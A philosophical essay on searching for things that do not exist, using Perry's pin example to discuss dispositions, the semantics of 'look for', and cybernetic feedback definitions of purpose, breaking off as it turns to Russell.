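### This door, or any lock of that shape

An example from the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker bears directly on Perry's problem. In *Causality and Properties* (1980), he observed that his front door key had the power to open his front door and also the power to open locks of a certain design. If someone replaced the lock on the door, the key would lose the first power without changing. Removing the second would require filing the key down or bending it.

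The chemist Robert Boyle had noticed the other side of this in *The Origin of Forms and Qualities* (1666). He imagined the smith who made the first lock and then made a key for it. The lock became something the key could open, although the smith had added nothing to the lock's iron.

Philosophers call a property intrinsic if a thing has it whatever its surroundings are like, so that any perfect duplicate would have it too. A key's power to open any lock of a certain shape is intrinsic, but its power to open this door is extrinsic because it depends on which lock the door has. Philosophers disagree about whether an extrinsic power is a disposition at all. David Lewis, in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), held that perfect duplicates under the same laws of nature must have the same dispositions. On that view the key has only the general power, and it is a separate fact that this door has a lock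 of the right kind.

Jennifer McKitrick disagreed in *A Case for Extrinsic Dispositions* (2003). She argued that a key's power to open this door has all the usual marks of a disposition. It has a characteristic result, the door opening, and circumstances in which that result comes about, and the door would open if someone turned the key in it. She also gives the example of weight, since the same object has a different weight on the Moon. Her argument is persuasive, because people attribute and rely on extrinsic powers in the same way as intrinsic ones.

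Perry's problem depends on which kind of power a search involves, not on who is right about the word "disposition". If the neighbour melts down the only pin for miles, the searcher can no longer find that particular pin but is still searching for a pin, so the search cannot consist in the ability to find a particular pin. If there are no pins anywhere, the searcher has no such ability to begin with. Perry needs a readiness to take and use a pin, which the searcher has whatever the house contains. This readiness is the counterpart of a key's power to open any lock of a certain shape.

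This also shows how far Perry had to move from Holt. Holt's boy responds specifically to the fish in the pond. Emptying the pond destroys that response, just as changing a lock destroys the key's power to open the door. The boy's readiness for fish remains, and that is the part Perry needs.

Perry could place this readiness in the searcher alone and still reject the picture of the mind as sealed in a shell, though the two may seem to conflict. In *Motor-Affective Psychology*, the chapter before *The Object of Interest*, he denied that feelings and motives have any "narrow location within the envelope of the skin", and he wanted a concept that would connect the organism with its environment. A key has its shape by itself, yet we cannot say what the shape enables it to do without mentioning locks. Similarly, the readiness can belong to the searcher alone even though we have to mention pins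 to describe it.

The drawback is that Perry can explain searches for a kind of thing much more easily than searches for an individual. If the searcher would have the same readiness in any surroundings, that readiness fits a perfect copy of the grandmother's pin as well as the pin itself. If the grandmother had owned the pin, one could add that the searcher is connected with it, perhaps through having once seen it on her collar. But she never owned one, so there is nothing for the searcher to be connected with, and Perry cannot appeal to a power that depends on the surroundings, which would be the natural way to tie the search to one pin.

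### Why a fragile glass has no goal

U. T. Place and George Molnar argued that every disposition has the directedness Brentano found in the mind. On their view, a glass's fragility is directed at a breaking that may never happen, much as a search may be for a pin that does not exist. Place concluded in *Intentionality as the Mark of the Dispositional* (1996) that this directedness marks out dispositions in general, not minds in particular. Molnar called it "physical intentionality" in his posthumous *Powers* (2003).

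If they are right, Perry's answer needs no special theory of goals without an object. A searcher's readiness for a pin would be one more disposition directed at something that may never occur, like the fragility of a glass that never breaks. But the same reasoning seems to give the glass the goal of breaking, which nobody wants to say it has. The glass even has something like a hypothetical complement, since a hammer blow is what it would take for its fragility to show.

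Place's view already contains a reply. If directedness is not a sign of mind, then finding it in a glass gives us no reason to credit the glass with purposes. Goal-directed behaviour would be directedness with something added. Perry's notion of docility is a good candidate for the addition, because a glass has none. When a tap with a spoon fails to break it, the glass does not try another way of breaking, and it does not learn from a fall it survives. Perry described a man "spoiling for a fight" who is ready to fight as the glass is ready to break, but who also makes enemies so as to have someone to hit.

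Perry thought the choice of words was partly optional even here. In *The Object of Interest* he allowed people to speak of "quasi-interests" or "proto-interests" in simpler things, as long as they still distinguished those things from a person who acts on an expectation. By that standard, calling a glass "directed at breaking" does little harm unless we think it explains what the searcher is doing.

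One can also deny that the glass is directed at anything. On this view, calling it fragile means that it would break if something struck it, and we mention breaking only because we use it to classify glasses. This view assumes less, and Perry can accept it. His argument requires that a present condition of the searcher settle what would complete that condition. It does not matter whether we describe this as pointing or as a fact about what would happen.

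We can find out what a key would open by measuring it, and whether a piece of glass would shatter by studying it in a laboratory, without waiting for either to happen. The key's shape explains why it would turn the lock, and the glass's structure explains why it would shatter. But Perry described little in the pin hunter that we could examine in this way. A half-extended hand is visible, but the person may be about to hand over a letter or greet a friend, and someone rummaging in a drawer may show no posture specific to pins. Perry admitted that finding out what someone is referring to or thinking about takes "time and pains" and often fails. In practice, we identify the readiness by what the person says and does, and by what we suppose the person would do with a pin. If the readiness were nothing more than this, it could not explain why the person would take the pin in the way that the key's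 shape explains why the lock would turn.

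## What does "it is looking for a pin" say when there is no pin?

Anyone who watches the search through the drawers, and perhaps asks about it, will report that the person is looking for a pin. The report can be true even if there is no pin in the house. This may seem surprising because "she looked for a pin" has the same verb-and-object form as "she kicked a pin", and nobody can kick a pin unless there is one. Philosophers and linguists disagree about what in the meaning of "look for" explains the difference, and about what has to exist when someone searches for a thing that does not.

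### Kicking and looking for

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Transitive Verbs* gives three marks that separate verbs like "seek" and "want" from verbs like "kick".

- Existence: people can search for a fountain of eternal youth, but they cannot stumble across one unless it exists.
- No particular object: Oedipus can seek a member of his family, but no particular one. He cannot embrace a member of his family, but no particular one.
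- Redescription: Lois Lane may be looking for Superman without looking for Clark Kent, although they are the same man. If she kicked Superman, she would kick Clark Kent.

The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe thought that these features belong together. In *Metaphysics and the Philosophy of Mind* (1981), she wrote that one can think of a man without thinking of a man of any particular height, but one cannot hit a man of no particular height. Since a thought can leave out the man's height, it can leave out other truths about him too, so the thinker will not have him in mind under every true description.

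The marks do not always occur together, though. A sports team can need a better coach when there are none to be had, and it need not be any specific coach. Yet "need" allows redescription. In the encyclopedia's example, a thirsty man believes that H₂O is a kind of rat poison, so he wants water but does not want H₂O. He still needs H₂O. Redescription fails for wanting because wanting depends on how the man thinks of the thing. A need can be for something that does not exist without anyone thinking of it, so the pin's absence is not enough to show that the searcher has a thought about pins.

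### Some pin, or a certain pin

In *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes*, the American logician W. V. Quine (1956) distinguished two readings of such sentences. If Ernest is hunting lions in Africa, he may be after a certain lion, such as one that has escaped from a circus. Quine called this the relational sense. More probably, any lion would do, which is the notional sense. Similarly, someone who wants a sloop, a kind of sailing boat, may want only "relief from slooplessness". Lions and sloops exist, so the notional reading is not limited to things that do not exist.

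On the relational reading, "the searcher is looking for a pin" means:

∃x (x is a pin ∧ the searcher seeks x)

The symbol ∃x means "there is at least one thing, call it x, such that", and ∧ means "and". The formula therefore states that there is a pin which the searcher seeks, and it is false if there are no pins. On the notional reading, the sentence means:

The searcher strives that ∃x (x is a pin ∧ the searcher finds x)

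Here ∃x comes after "strives that", so the existence of a pin is part of what the searcher is trying to make true. Someone who asserts the formula does not assert that there is a pin.

Quine's paraphrase replaces the goal-object with a goal-state, finding a pin. The searcher still stands in a relation to something, but now to a proposition, which is what a "that" clause expresses. A proposition can be false, so the searcher can strive for it even when the house has no pins.

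The grandmother's silver pin is harder to classify because the searcher has one particular pin in mind and would not accept another, which sounds relational. The relational formula is still false, because the grandmother never owned a silver pin and so there is no particular pin that the searcher is looking for. We have to use the notional formula with a longer description: the searcher strives that there be a silver pin which the grandmother left behind and which the searcher finds.

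The linguist Barbara Partee objected that "strive to find" cannot give the full meaning of every search verb, since groping for a pin is not the same as rummaging about for one. Quine's defenders can keep the original verb and say that the person is rummaging in order to find a pin. But English grammar shows little sign of a hidden "find". "She will need a pin tomorrow" can mean that the need will arise tomorrow or that tomorrow is when she must have the pin, which suggests that "tomorrow" can modify an unspoken "have". But "She will look for a pin tomorrow" can only mean that the looking will happen tomorrow. This is good evidence against Quine's formula as an account of English grammar, but weaker evidence against it as a statement of when the report is true.

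Quine worried more about what the searcher is supposed to be related to. Someone can hunt unicorns without hunting griffins. The class of unicorn finders and the class of griffin finders are the same, because both are empty, so the difference between the hunts has to lie in the attributes of finding a unicorn and finding a griffin, which differ even though nobody has either. The same is true of hunting a pin and hunting a button if there are no pins or buttons anywhere. But Quine distrusted attributes and propositions because he could find no clear rule for when two of them are the same. He suggested relating the person instead to a sentence, which the person need not understand.

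### Seeking as a relation to a property

The American logician Richard Montague managed without a hidden "find". In his system, the notional reading of the report is

seek(^(a(pin)))(s)

where s is the searcher and "pin" picks out the pins. The expression a(pin) stands for a property of properties, namely belonging to at least one pin. Sharpness has this property if at least one pin is sharp. The sign ^ turns an expression into its intension, a rule that gives what the expression would stand for in each possible situation. "Seek" then relates the searcher to that rule.

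The sign ^ handles missing objects. In a world without pins or buttons, no property belongs to a pin or a button, so a(pin) and a(button) have the same extension. Their intensions still differ because other possible situations contain pins but no buttons. Looking for a pin is therefore different from looking for a button even where neither exists.

This treatment fails for impossible objects. No possible situation contains a largest whole number or a round square, so the two phrases have the same intension. Montague's formula would make looking for one the same as looking for the other, although a person could easily do one without the other. The perpetual motion machine causes less trouble if we count situations with different laws of nature as possible. Later logicians have built systems that draw finer distinctions, for example by taking propositions as basic instead of constructing them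 from possible situations.

Montague gave verbs like "get" the same pattern as "seek" and added a rule that nobody gets a thing of a certain kind unless one exists. "Kick" would need such a rule too. It is odd to treat kicking and seeking alike and leave the obvious difference to an extra rule, but one can avoid this by giving ordinary verbs a different pattern.

It is harder to understand what seeking a property of properties would be. The linguist Thomas Ede Zimmermann simplified the proposal by relating the searcher to the ordinary property of being a pin. His version cannot easily cover every search, since the police may be looking for everyone who witnessed an incident without knowing who or how many they are. It also doesn't explain how the searcher is related to the property, which is plainly not what the searcher hopes to find.

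Friederike Moltmann, Mark Richard and Graeme Forbes explain the connection by what would happen if the search succeeded. On Forbes's version, a search is of the a-pin kind if the searcher finds a pin in every course of events in which the search succeeds. The property then classifies the search, as "northbound" classifies a train, which avoids the odd suggestion that the searcher is looking for a property.

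However, the definition depends on our already knowing what would count as success. It also fails for impossible goals if we take it literally. No course of events ends with someone finding the largest whole number, so it is trivially true that every successful course of events includes finding a pin, and the mathematician looking for that number would count as looking for a pin.

### Objects in the mind and objects that do not exist

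Others have tried to give the search an object. Brentano would at first have said that the pin exists in the act of seeking it, but he later rejected "inexistent objects" and said that such an act is only something like a relation. Anscombe objected to substituting an idea for the missing object. The Greeks worshipped Zeus, not their idea of Zeus, even though Zeus does not exist. And if we say the object is an idea whenever the thing is missing, we should say the same when the thing exists, which would mean that people who think of Winston Churchill are really thinking of their idea of him.

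Brentano's student Alexius Meinong put the object outside the mind. He held that some objects have properties even though they don't exist, so the silver pin can be silver without being anywhere. A philosopher who accepts this can keep the relation claim and reject the existence claim.

If the search is for a nonexistent pin, it is hard to say which one when the searcher would accept any pin. An ordinary pin has a definite length, but the searcher is not looking for a pin of any definite length. The American philosopher Edward Zalta's version of this view avoids the difficulty by distinguishing exemplifying a property, as a real pen exemplifies being a pen, from encoding it, as an abstract object can. On his account, if John is looking for a pen but no particular one, he stands in the seeking relation to an abstract object that encodes being a pen and need not encode a length.

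Zalta's argument for such objects starts from the inference that if John is looking in his briefcase for a pen, he is looking for something, as he would say if asked. Zalta can explain this inference by relating John to an abstract object. A simpler explanation is that "he is looking for something" means only that he is engaged in some search. An abstract object would also be of no use to John, because he could not write with it.

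Anscombe's comparison with grammar also weakens the case for special objects. If a teacher uses "John sent Mary a book" as an example in a grammar lesson and asks what the sentence says John sent, the right answer is "a book", but it makes no sense to ask which book. Nobody concludes that John sent Mary a special object called a direct object. In the same way, we can correctly answer "a pin" when someone asks what the searcher is looking for, even if the answer names no pin, idea or abstract object.

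### One witch for two people

Still, Meinong's view has an advantage when two people think about the same nonexistent thing. In 1967 the philosopher Peter Geach introduced a sentence that has puzzled logicians since: "Hob thinks a witch blighted Bob's mare, and Nob thinks she killed Cob's sow." *Intentional Identity and Coordination* describes a case where the sentence seems true. There are no witches, but the local paper reports that one is terrorising the town. Hob and Nob, who have never heard of each other, both read the story, and each blames the witch for what happened to his friend's animal.

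The relational reading is false, since it requires a witch whom both men suspect. A notional reading puts "there is a witch" inside Hob's belief, so "she" in Nob's belief cannot refer back to it. Giving Nob a separate belief that some witch killed Cob's sow does not link the two beliefs, because it would also be true if the men had heard unrelated rumours about different witches. Replacing "she" with "the witch who blighted Bob's mare" also fails, because Nob may know nothing about Bob's mare.

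Searches raise the same problem. Suppose two cousins grew up with the story of their grandmother's pin, and each is now looking for it. One imagines a pearl on the end and the other doesn't. They seem to be looking for the same pin, although their notional reports differ. A stranger with a similar family legend might be looking for a pin that fits one cousin's description exactly, but it would be a different pin.

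On Meinong's view, the cousins are related to one nonexistent pin and the stranger to another. *Which witch is which?* (2018) argues against explaining a shared focus by appeal to nonexistent, mythical or merely possible objects. One reason to doubt such explanations is that we need some ground for saying that the cousins are looking for the same pin and the stranger for a different one. The obvious ground is that the cousins heard the same story, but then the nonexistent pin adds little to the explanation.

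Ninan (2024), in *A Relationist Theory of Intentional Identity*, argues that facts about what two people believe do not in general reduce to facts about what a single person believes. If the same holds for searching, the cousins' searches converge because of a relation between the cousins, which no description of either one's readiness will capture. A similar problem arises in explaining how one person's searches for the silver pin on Monday and Friday converge.

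### Chisholm's challenge to readiness

Brentano had also claimed that only mental phenomena are directed at objects in this way. The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm restated the claim as one about language and used it against behaviourism. Niel points out in *Intencionalidade e Compromisso Lógico-Linguístico* that this involves two theses: that the object of an attitude may not exist, and that only mental phenomena have such objects. One can accept the first and reject the second, as Place did when he attributed the same directedness to a fragile glass.

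Chisholm (1952), in *Intentionality and the Theory of Signs*, contrasted two statements about Diogenes. If Diogenes sits in his tub, there must be a tub, but he can look for an honest man even if there are none. Chisholm called a simple statement intentional if it uses a name or description without implying either that something fits it or that nothing does. He admitted that statements about physical dispositions can pass this test, but thought we could always reword them so that they don't. "The roof is vulnerable to future hurricanes" becomes "if there should be future hurricanes, the roof would be damaged". He challenged behaviourists to do the same for "looks for" and "expects".

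One behaviourist proposal was that a sign works as a substitute for what it signifies, as in Hull's account of how a creature reacts to an absent stimulus. On this view, a bell signifies food to a dog because it affects the dog as food would. Chisholm asked how similar the effects must be. If one shared effect is enough, every stimulus signifies every other, since all stimuli cause some nerve activity. If the bell must have all the effects of food, it signifies food only if the dog tries to eat it.

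He thought it more promising to define an expectation as a bodily state that a particular event would fulfil and that the absence of that event would upset. But suppose Jones expects to meet his aunt at the railway station. He might meet her and take her for someone else, or go to the bus terminal by mistake. The definition works only if we add that he recognises her, has the right beliefs about where he is, and looks for her. A definition of looking for a pin would have a similar problem, since the searcher might mistake the pin for a bit of wire and push it aside.

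In *Perceiving*, Chisholm applied the point to the words Perry relied on, "set for" and "ready for." A person can be ready for a visitor who does not exist, or for a visitor but no particular one, even though being ready sounds like a plain fact about a body. Explaining "she is looking for a pin" by saying that she is ready for a pin therefore replaces one intentional expression with another.

Chisholm showed that several definitions fail, but that does not prove that nobody can find a better one. He allowed that simple expectations in animals and infants might have a purely physical description, and he thought it was a question for psychology whether the bell puts the dog in a bodily state that food would reinforce. Perry needs a similar description of searching.

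### A kind of thing that would fit

Perry's teacher William James had come close to the hypothetical complement in an 1895 address, reprinted in *The Meaning of Truth*. James wrote that a stone in one field may "fit" a hole in another, but until somebody carries it there, fitting is only a name for the fact that this could happen. He said the same about thinking of the tigers in India. Part of what makes our thought a thought of tigers is that we would accept a real tiger and reject a jaguar shown to us as one. We can reject the jaguar whether or not there are any tigers.

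Like James's stone, Perry's searcher has a complement that we describe by its kind. The property of being a pin is enough to describe what would complete the search, so we don't need a nonexistent pin. This puts Perry closer to Zimmermann and Forbes than to Meinong.

The property may be narrower than the word we use in the report. Perseus has to kill a gorgon, so he is looking for a mortal one, and he is in trouble if he finds one of her immortal sisters. It still seems natural to say that he is looking for a gorgon. On Perry's account, we can accept that report as true but incomplete, because only a mortal gorgon would complete what Perseus is ready to do.

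None of these treatments settles which property belongs to which searcher. The formulas for the pin hunter and the button hunter differ by a single word, and the logic shows what follows from each word but not which facts about the two people make "pin" correct for one and "button" for the other. Quine was willing to describe even a mouse's fear of a cat by relating the mouse to an English sentence. He compared this to calling a prehistoric ocean current clockwise, which was true because of how the water moved, even though there were no clocks then. We do not yet know which facts about a person similarly make it true that they are looking for a pin.

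## Does the missing target defeat definitions of purpose by feedback?

One proposal about which facts matter came from engineering. During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns at planes that would have moved by the time the shells arrived. The project did not succeed, but according to *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as narrowing the gap between the current state and an intended one. For the gunners, the gap was between the plane and the exploding shells.

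Wiener and Bigelow turned this idea into a general account of purpose with the Mexican physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) argued that animals and machines alike behave teleologically when their errors in relation to a goal correct what they do. The paper helped to found cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. If the paper is right, someone reaching for a visible pin is after the pin because its position keeps correcting the hand. It is not obvious what could correct someone searching a house that has no pin.

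### How the authors defined a goal

Rosenblueth and his co-authors proposed studying a thing by recording how its surroundings affect it (its input) and how it changes its surroundings (its output), while ignoring how it works inside. They counted any change in a thing's relation to its surroundings as behaviour, then divided this large class into smaller ones.

- Active or passive: in active behaviour the thing itself supplies the energy. A thrown stone is passive, because all its energy comes from the throw.
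- Purposeful or random: purposeful behaviour is active behaviour that an observer may interpret as directed to a goal.
- With or without feedback: a snake striking at a frog moves too fast for anything its eyes report to change the strike, so it has no feedback on the way. Only purposeful behaviour with feedback counts as teleological.
- Predictive or not: a cat runs towards the place where the mouse is going to be, whereas an amoeba merely follows whatever attracts it. Hitting a moving target with a stone takes two predictions, one for the target and one for the stone.

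"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines a goal as a final condition in which the behaving object reaches "a definite correlation in ..." with another object or event. A torpedo hitting a ship would be an example.

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow admitted that it was vague to define purposeful behavior as behavior that "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal, but they thought we all know purpose from voluntary action. Someone who decides to drink chooses a result, the glass at the mouth, and not which muscles to contract in which order. The three also denied that every machine has a purpose of its own. A clock runs in an orderly way but not towards any final condition, and a gun can fire at random even though people use guns for a purpose. They thought a torpedo that steers itself towards its target was different, because reaching the target is part of how it works.

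Feedback means that part of what a thing does comes back to affect it. In an amplifier with positive feedback, some of the output returns and strengthens the input. Negative feedback works against an error. If a hand reaching for a glass drifts to the left, for example, the person sees the gap and moves it back to the right. When the corrections are too strong, each one can overshoot by more than the last. This happens to patients with damage to the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, when they lift a glass of water. The hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. According to Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, Wiener asked Rosenblueth whether any illness made people overshoot as machines with this fault did, and Rosenblueth immediately named this one. The match between the machines and the patients supports the idea that feedback guides reaching,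 though in this case the object being reached for exists.

Rosenblueth and colleagues then claimed that all purposeful behaviour "may be considered to require negative feed-back", because reaching a goal requires "some signals from the goal" at some time. This changes the meaning of "goal", which they had defined as a final condition, or goal-state. A condition that has not yet come about cannot send signals. Only the goal-object can, which in the torpedo's case is the ship.

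The claim about signals also fits badly with the end of their paper, where they called purposefulness "quite independent of causality". They wanted to avoid suggesting that a future result causes the behaviour that leads to it. Nahas thinks they most probably meant that causes belong to the study of a thing's inner workings, and purposes to the study of its outward behaviour. But a signal from a ship is caused by the ship, which therefore has to exist.

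### A torpedo with and without a ship

Suppose a torpedo has a microphone on each side of its nose. If a ship lies to the right, its engines sound louder in the right microphone (R) than in the left (L). The error is

e = R − L

and the rudder turns the torpedo to the right by an amount proportional to e. As the nose comes round towards the ship, e shrinks and the rudder straightens. If the torpedo turns too far, e becomes negative and the rudder brings it back. If the ship changes course, e changes too, and the torpedo follows. Everything in the 1943 definition has a counterpart here. The goal is contact with the ship, the engine noise is the signal from the goal, and e is the margin of error.

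If the same torpedo is fired into an empty sea, both microphones pick up the same faint background noise, so e stays close to zero and the torpedo runs straight until its battery is flat. With no ship, there are no signals from the goal, so the run has no purpose by the 1943 definition. Yet the torpedo is in the same working order as before and would have turned towards a ship if there had been one.

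The missing target defeats the requirement of signals, but we can rescue the definition of a goal by reading "another object" notionally, as we read "looking for a pin" when any pin will do. The goal is then that there be some ship that the torpedo hits, and this is a possible condition even in an empty sea. The notional reading can't rescue the requirement of signals, because a signal has to come from some actual thing. We also can't define the goal as whatever final condition the torpedo reaches. In an empty sea, its goal would then be to lie on the seabed with a flat battery, and the goal of someone who looks for a pin and doesn't find one would be to give up.

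Missing goal-objects do not all cause the same trouble, since the definition requires signals from the goal only "at some time". If the ship stops its engines when the torpedo is halfway there, the torpedo has already received signals from it. If the frog jumps clear during the snake's strike, the snake has already seen it. In another of the original examples, a bloodhound follows a trail, and the scent can guide it even hours after the fugitive has driven away. The definition therefore allows for a goal-object that has gone, provided it left some signal behind, but not for one that was never there.

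One of their own examples is still a problem for them. They imagined a machine that someone has set to hit a shining object although it cannot detect light. It receives no signal from the object, and they listed it as purposeful behaviour without feedback, right beside their claim that all purposeful behaviour requires feedback. Nahas suggests that they used "feedback" in two senses, and that behaviour such as the snake's strike needs a signal from the goal only to start it. That explains the snake, but the blind machine does not get even a starting signal, unless we count what the person who aimed it saw. In that case its purpose comes from that person, as a gun's does.

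Searching the drawers involves a good deal of feedback. The searcher uses the sight of each handle to correct the hand's movement, so the 1943 account can explain each reach as behaviour directed at a handle. It does not explain why the person goes on to the next drawer after finding only string, because that explanation has to refer to the pin, and the searcher receives no signal from a pin.

### Taylor's objections and the reply

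The philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) pointed out in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* that if behaviour is any change in relation to the surroundings, a perfectly still object exhibits behaviour whenever things move around it, as a milestone would when a car went past.

Taylor also complained that the paper used the word "correlation" only once and never defined it. He noted that it ordinarily means only that two things stand in some mutual relationship. Sometimes it means a constant relationship between kinds of things, such as the one between the hands of a clock. Taylor thought the stricter meaning would make no difference to the paper's argument, but it makes some difference when the target is missing. A torpedo cannot stand in any mutual relationship to a ship that does not exist, but a constant relationship between kinds could still hold. For example, torpedoes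 of this design could end up hitting ships even though this one has no ship to hit.

Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, remarking that he seemed to object to almost everything in their earlier paper. They defended treating people and machines alike with an example quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*. A car follows a man along a road, clearly in order to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to our analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls were guiding it instead of a human driver.

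As long as there is a man on the road, it is hard to name a difference between the machine and the driver. But suppose that what looks like a man in the dusk is a scarecrow. Light from the scarecrow steers the car whether the machine or the driver is in control, so by the 1943 definition the scarecrow is the goal-object for both. We might accept that for the machine, but the driver was trying to run down a man and would lose interest on realizing it was a scarecrow. Rosenblueth and Wiener could fairly reply that a better machine would also turn away at that point. But that reply gives up the idea that the goal-object is whatever sends the signals, because the better machine's goal depends on what it would accept or reject.

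Nahas notes that in the reply they also widened their definition to include passive purposeful behaviour, such as that of a compass needle or a roulette wheel with a weight on one side. In 1943 they had used an ordinary roulette wheel as an example of a device built to have no purpose. The new examples bring back what Perry had excluded when he distinguished maintaining a state from merely settling into one. They also differ from a searcher when the target is missing. A person looking for a pin in a house without pins is still looking for one, but a compass needle shielded from every magnetic field rests wherever it happens to stop, and nobody would say that it is still looking for north.

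Taylor published a rejoinder, also in 1950. He conceded that the reply had cleared up some difficulties and had rightly objected that he had not said what he himself meant by purpose, but he denied that this weakened his criticisms. He then gave an account of purpose in terms of belief and desire. He also noted that Perry had reviewed a virtually identical thesis in 1917, with the thermostat and the governor of a steam engine among his examples. Perry rejected it because a thermostat goes on switching the furnace on whether or not this warms the house.

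The close similarity between the two discussions may not be a coincidence. As a graduate student at Harvard, Wiener attended seminars given by Perry and Holt, and he later wrote to Perry from Cambridge. But Nahas, who traces these connections, calls the evidence that Perry and Holt influenced cybernetics limited and circumstantial.

### A state in place of a thing

The American philosopher Israel Scheffler named the problem "the difficulty of the missing goal-object" in *Thoughts on Teleology* (1959). A cat can wait for a mouse at a hole where no mouse has ever lived, even though no mouse is there to send it signals. Scheffler also worried that one piece of behaviour may fit several goals, which is a problem even when there is a mouse in the hole.

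The philosopher of biology William Wimsatt thought that such critics had not challenged the idea of feedback itself. In *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’* (1970), he wrote that Taylor and Scheffler objected mainly to treating the behaving thing as a "black box", whose internal workings do not matter, and to calling the result "teleological". If he was right, someone might keep feedback and change the rest of the definition.

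The simplest change is to drop the goal-object and speak only of a goal-state, as later cyberneticians did. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Goal-directedness* describes goals as states of affairs that a system tries to achieve and maintain despite obstacles. This description fits a thermostat well. The room is not yet at the goal temperature, but it exists, so the thermostat can compare the room's temperature with the goal without a signal from any distant object.

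Having a pin in hand is also a state that has not come about yet, but nothing in the search plays the part of the room's temperature. A thermostat's error has a size, which shrinks as the room warms. The torpedo's error also has a direction, which determines which way the rudder turns. But an empty hand is no nearer to holding a pin after three drawers than after one, and in a house without pins it makes no sense to ask how far away the pin is. The error can keep the searcher going, but it cannot guide where to look next. So the change makes the goal describable in the pinless house, but sacrifices the "margin of error" that made feedback a precise idea.

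It also leaves us needing a way to pick out the goal-state. For a working thermostat, we can look at the temperature the room keeps returning to. But if that were enough in general, too many things would have goals. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau contrasts a woodpecker hunting for grubs with a pendulum returning to rest. If we judged by end states alone, we would get both wrong, because the pendulum reliably reaches its end state but has no goal, while the woodpecker has a goal but may never find a grub.

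### Signals from earlier targets

One can also keep the goal-object and look for its signals in the past. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* mentions people finding their misplaced car keys, and argues that past experience guides them, not some future event. Suppose the keys fell into a furnace this morning and melted, and the owner doesn't know. The owner searches the coat pockets and the hall table as if the keys still existed, because that is where they have been before.

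This needs hardly any change to the 1943 paper, which required only signals at some time. Past dealings with the keys can also explain, better than Perry's account of readiness does, why the owner is searching for these keys and not someone else's perfect copy. For the torpedo, we could count earlier firings. The one in the empty sea would be seeking ships because others of the same design had turned towards ships and hit them. This is the kind of constant relationship that Taylor mentioned.

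The problem is the same as for Hull's substitute stimuli, because the searcher must have encountered the thing before, and nobody has encountered a perpetual motion machine or the grandmother's silver pin. Those searchers have plausibly dealt with wheels and weights, or with silver and pins, and combined them into an idea of what they seek. But then the search is for that pin because the searcher did this combining, and no longer because of a signal from the pin.

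Past signals also differ from feedback in what they do. The ship's noise corrects the torpedo's course while it is running. A pin found last year does not correct this year's search, although it may explain why the search began with the sewing drawer. So someone who relies on past targets is defining the goal by history and only adding feedback to that definition.

### Feedback from the searcher's own condition

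Taylor's discussion contains the start of another solution, although he was only restating his opponents' idea. He wrote in a footnote that negative feedback occurs when the effects of a thing's behaviour act back on the thing to oppose what it is doing. This definition mentions neither a goal nor signals from one. Taken loosely, it covers too much. A falling stone, for example, pushes air aside, and the air resists the fall. But the definition does show that feedback always arrives at the behaving thing, and that the thing's own state at that moment is what matters.

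Yin builds on this in *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, arguing that organisms are collections of negative feedback systems that control their own perceptual inputs. Roughly, they act to perceive what they are set to perceive. For the pin hunter, the error is the difference between the sight of a pin and the sight of string. Both sides of this comparison are in the searcher, who can make it even though the house has no pin. Light from the string reaches the eye, and the mismatch sends the searcher on to the next drawer.

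The torpedo shows why we have to choose the right perception. If it controls the difference between its microphones' signals, keeping it at zero, an empty sea counts as complete success, because the error e is as close to zero there as when the torpedo is heading straight for a ship. Suppose instead that its makers set it to seek a loud noise ahead, and to run in widening circles for as long as it detects no sound. In an empty sea the error then stays large and the torpedo keeps circling. This is feedback, since silence is an input like any other, and it is a good model of a search without a target.

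But the torpedo is now seeking a noise. A ship could tow a noise-maker on a long cable, and once the torpedo had turned towards it, there would be no error left to correct. Similarly, if the searcher were only controlling the sight of a pin, a good photograph of one at the bottom of the drawer would end the search. Yin's view can answer this, because a person can check several perceptions together. The pin has to look right, feel sharp and hold up the hem, and a photograph wouldn't feel sharp. With enough tests, few things except pins will pass. But a perfect copy of the grandmother's pin would also pass, as it would with Perry's readiness.

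Hunger seems to be the best case for this approach, because the shortage that drives Lillie's animals to search is inside them. Nahas observes that self-regulation serves to keep living things alive, and that the machines cyberneticians built never captured this. A torpedo, for example, destroys itself when it reaches its goal. However, an animal digging for beetles and one looking for berries may have the same shortage, so the shortage better explains why an animal searches than what it is searching for. Appealing to the shortage also invites Perry's objection that hunger is for food, not for the end of hunger.

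Unlike a shortage of food, a shortage of pins is not a state of the person's body. But to recognise that a piece of string is not a pin, the searcher has to compare it with some standard, and that standard has to be in the searcher because there is no pin elsewhere. Rosenblueth and colleagues described something similar when they said that a person about to drink selects a purpose and lets the movements follow, which they called a physiological fact. A person could presumably select the purpose of finding a pin in the same way, whether or not there is a pin in the house. But their method required them to ignore what goes on inside the person, so they could not use this fact to identify the goal of a piece of behaviour.

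Some philosophers have defended that restriction because we recognise goals by watching what creatures do. The biologist Ernst Mayr explained goal-directed processes by an inner program, and Ernest Nagel objected that nobody can see the program when judging that a process has a goal. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, finds this unconvincing because how we can tell that a process is goal-directed is a separate question from what makes it so. He is right, and this removes one reason for the restriction.

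Mayr held that feedback helps a process reach its endpoint more precisely despite disturbances, but is not what makes the process goal-directed. This is a fair assessment of the 1943 paper, whose best examples all involve hitting or grasping something that is there. But it understates the role of feedback in the torpedo that circles in silence. Feedback does more than improve that torpedo's aim, because the continuing error keeps it circling, and a loud enough noise would end the circling. That noise never comes, just as no pin ever turns up in the drawers, so to say what the torpedo or the person searching the drawers is after, we have to say what would close the gap if it came.

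## Can a goal be defined by what would end the search?

In *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), Bertrand Russell tried to identify a creature's goal from how its activity stops. He thought that wanting must show in what animals do, because we can tell what they want even though we know nothing of their minds except what we infer from their actions. A hungry animal is restless, visits places where food often turns up, and sniffs and peers about. Once it has eaten enough, it may lie down and sleep. Russell generalised from such cases in three definitions.

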